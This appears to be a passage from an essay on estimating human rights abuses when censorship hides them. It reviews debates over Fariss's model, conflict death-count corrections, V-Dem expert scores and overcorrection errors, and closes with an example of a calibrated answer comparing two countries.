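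The model can separate a stricter standard from worse conduct only if α stays fixed for some of the data. Fariss let α change from year to year for eight scores based on human rights reports, and held it constant for five datasets on genocide, mass killing and political executions. The people who maintain such datasets revise past years when new evidence appears, but nobody rewrites old Amnesty reports. With this fixed baseline, the estimates showed respect for human rights improving over time.

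Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, tested how much of this result came from the mass killings. They replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the improving trend was identical. They report in their online appendix that several ways of generating the random numbers gave similar trends. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

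Fariss (2019) replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* that Cingranelli and Filippov had misunderstood what changes. They had concentrated on how academics turn finished reports into scores, whereas the standard concerns how monitoring organisations write the reports. Fariss also presented simulations that supported the original conclusion.

The random-number test is less damaging than it sounds, but it shows the model's limits. If the model lets the strictness of the reports change freely every year, the reports can still show which governments behaved better than others in the same year, but they can hardly show whether the world improved. The trend therefore has to come from the data on killings. Mass killing probably did decline, but concluding that torture declined with it requires a further assumption, since a government could give up massacres while its police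 tortured as many people as before.

The model corrects comparisons between years but not between countries. In any one year it applies the same standard to Sweden, whose openness worsens its torture scores, and to a state that admits no investigators. Researchers could let α depend on press freedom as well, but they would then need a baseline that censorship does not affect. Mass killings are the best candidate because they are hard to hide, though some stayed hidden for decades.

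### Asking the people who count the dead

Another approach is to ask the people who compile the records how much they think they miss. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts deaths in armed conflicts from news and other reports, and its coders are deliberately cautious. If a report mentions "many" deaths without a number, they enter three. In *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024), 13 of these coders judged how likely it was that an event's true death toll lay in various ranges, given the recorded number.

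The coders believed that small events were proportionally the most undercounted. Their answers implied that an event with one recorded death had actually killed about two people, and that an event with 100 recorded deaths had killed about 130. They thought that recorded tolls above about 23,000 were slightly too high on average.

These are the beliefs of well-informed people about their own work, and nobody checked them against a complete count. They also cover only events that reached the records. Vesco and colleagues cite Weidmann's finding that international news reported 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. If that share applied elsewhere, the missing events would matter more than the undercounted ones.

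Survey respondents answered separately for countries with good and bad information, but the final model leaves this distinction out because it added little accuracy and would have required a judgement about every event. The model therefore makes the same cautious adjustment to ten recorded deaths in an open society as to ten in a censored state, and doesn't correct for differences in how completely the two record deaths.

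Some events missing from a dataset are added later. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of ACLED's data on Africa every week for almost a year. For the week of 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June contained 445 events and a copy from December contained 870. Deadlier events entered the data sooner, while events in more restrictive political settings tended to enter later.

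A language model's training data stop at some date, before all the reports of recent events have come in, so recent months will look quieter than they were, especially in restrictive countries. Researchers can correct for late reports by measuring how much the counts for earlier weeks rose after they were first made. This correction does not account for events that nobody ever reports.

### Expert scores as an anchor

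Expert surveys such as V-Dem are the obvious reference point where there are no lists or reliable counts. Experts can adjust for censorship because they know more than the public record contains, but their judgements may shift with the tone of news coverage.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Expert-based scores showed democracy declining around the world, but indicators that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. The experts may have become harsher, but Little and Meng could not rule out that leaders had turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice.

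Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers answered in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and depend on choices about what to count. A government can hold regular elections while it takes over the courts and television stations. They also found little evidence in V-Dem's data that its experts had grown harsher over time.

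This dispute is mostly about trends. If every expert became equally harsh, the ranking of countries in a given year would hardly change, so the scores would still be useful for comparing an open society with a censored state. An error that affected only censored states would be more serious. V-Dem asks experts to grade descriptions of imaginary countries as well as real ones, which helps identify strict and lenient graders. But these descriptions state all the relevant facts, so they cannot be used to detect that an expert on a real country has never heard of a secret prison there.

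An expert score is therefore a better starting point than a count of news stories, but a model should treat it as an estimate with a margin of error.

### Correcting too far

The simplest correction divides the number of reports by the reporting rate, reversing the earlier formula for recorded wrongdoing. With 30 reports, a rate of 30% implies 100 incidents and a rate of 2% implies 1,500. Someone who knows only that the press is heavily censored may have no good reason to prefer one rate to the other, and can reach almost any verdict by choosing the rate.

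Small errors in the assumed reporting rate matter most when the rate is low. With 30 reports, lowering the rate from 60% to 50% raises the estimate from 50 incidents to 60, while lowering it from 3% to 2% raises the estimate from 1,000 to 1,500. A false report also inflates the estimate more when the rate is low, adding 50 incidents at a rate of 2%.

The correction can turn into a presumption of guilt when there are no reports at all. Suppose each torture case in a country has an independent 2% chance of becoming public. If there were 150 cases, the chance that none would become public is about 5%. The absence of reports is therefore just about compatible with 150 cases, but it fits zero cases better. A model that estimated 150 would be presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

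A related mistake is to treat reports of abuse as proof of guilt and the absence of reports as proof of a cover-up. No evidence could then count in a country's favour, although the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule showed that an absence of reports usually does, if only slightly. A model that allows for censorship should be able to identify evidence that would lower its estimate of abuse.

Researchers could use Cingranelli and Filippov's random-number test to check a language model for this mistake. They would replace the evidence in a file about an invented censored state with material drawn at random from other invented countries, and see whether the model's verdict changed.

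Double counting is harder to notice. Suppose the public record alone would earn a country 50 out of 100 for its treatment of prisoners, and experts who know about the censorship give it 30. A model that takes the experts' score and deducts another 20 for censorship arrives at 10. Broad indices can lead to the same mistake. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy already includes freedom of expression, so a model that lowers a country's score on it because the press is censored penalises the country twice. The World Press Freedom Index includes the safety of journalists, so anyone who uses it to estimate how much violence against journalists goes unreported may count the same attacks twice, once as reports and again in the correction.

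Officials in open societies can also misuse the argument by dismissing a damning report on police violence with the claim that their country only looks bad because it is honest. In the earlier example, allowing for unequal records may improve country A's position relative to B, but it raises the estimate of what A's own police did from 60 cases to 100, because dividing by a reporting rate below 100% makes a number larger. Only evidence that particular reports are false can lower the estimate, which is why unproved allegations, like some of those behind Sweden's torture scores, need investigation.

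### A model answer

An answer can avoid most of these mistakes by separating what is documented from what is estimated. Human rights groups face the same choice in their reports. *Transparent calibration*, an April 2026 article on the website OpenGlobalRights, argues for stating confidence levels and says communicating uncertainty "isn't a weakness".

Suppose a user asks whether the police torture more people in country A or country B, which have similar populations. Last year produced 60 well-supported reports from A and 30 from B. Researchers put the reporting rate between 50% and 80% in A, and between 2% and 30% in B. A good answer might read:

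> Courts, newspapers and human rights groups documented 60 cases of police torture in country A last year and 30 in country B. The police in each country are responsible for those cases, whatever happened in the other. A's record is more complete because victims there can sue and reporters can visit prisons. In B, the government controls the press and has jailed people for talking to foreign investigators, so most of the known cases come from people who have left the country. If between half and four-fifths of A's cases become public, A had about 75 to 120 in all. B's share could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, which would mean 100 to 1,500 cases. B's police therefore probably tortured more people, but nobody knows how many more. The estimate for B would be lower if independent inspectors visited regularly and found little abuse.

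The word "probably" is there because the two ranges overlap. If A's reporting rate were 50% and B's 30%, A would have had 120 cases and B 100. A reader who distrusts the ranges can ignore the third paragraph and still rely on the first.

Researchers could check whether a model's ranges are wide enough by giving it only documents from before the archives opened and having it estimate the scale of abuses that were hidden at the time. About nine in ten of its 90% confidence ranges should contain the figure that investigators later established. The test would leave out abuses that were never uncovered, so a good result would somewhat overstate the model's reliability.

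Many users want a one-sentence answer, which can still distinguish documented cases from the likely total: "A has more documented cases, but B probably has more in total, because far fewer of its cases become public."
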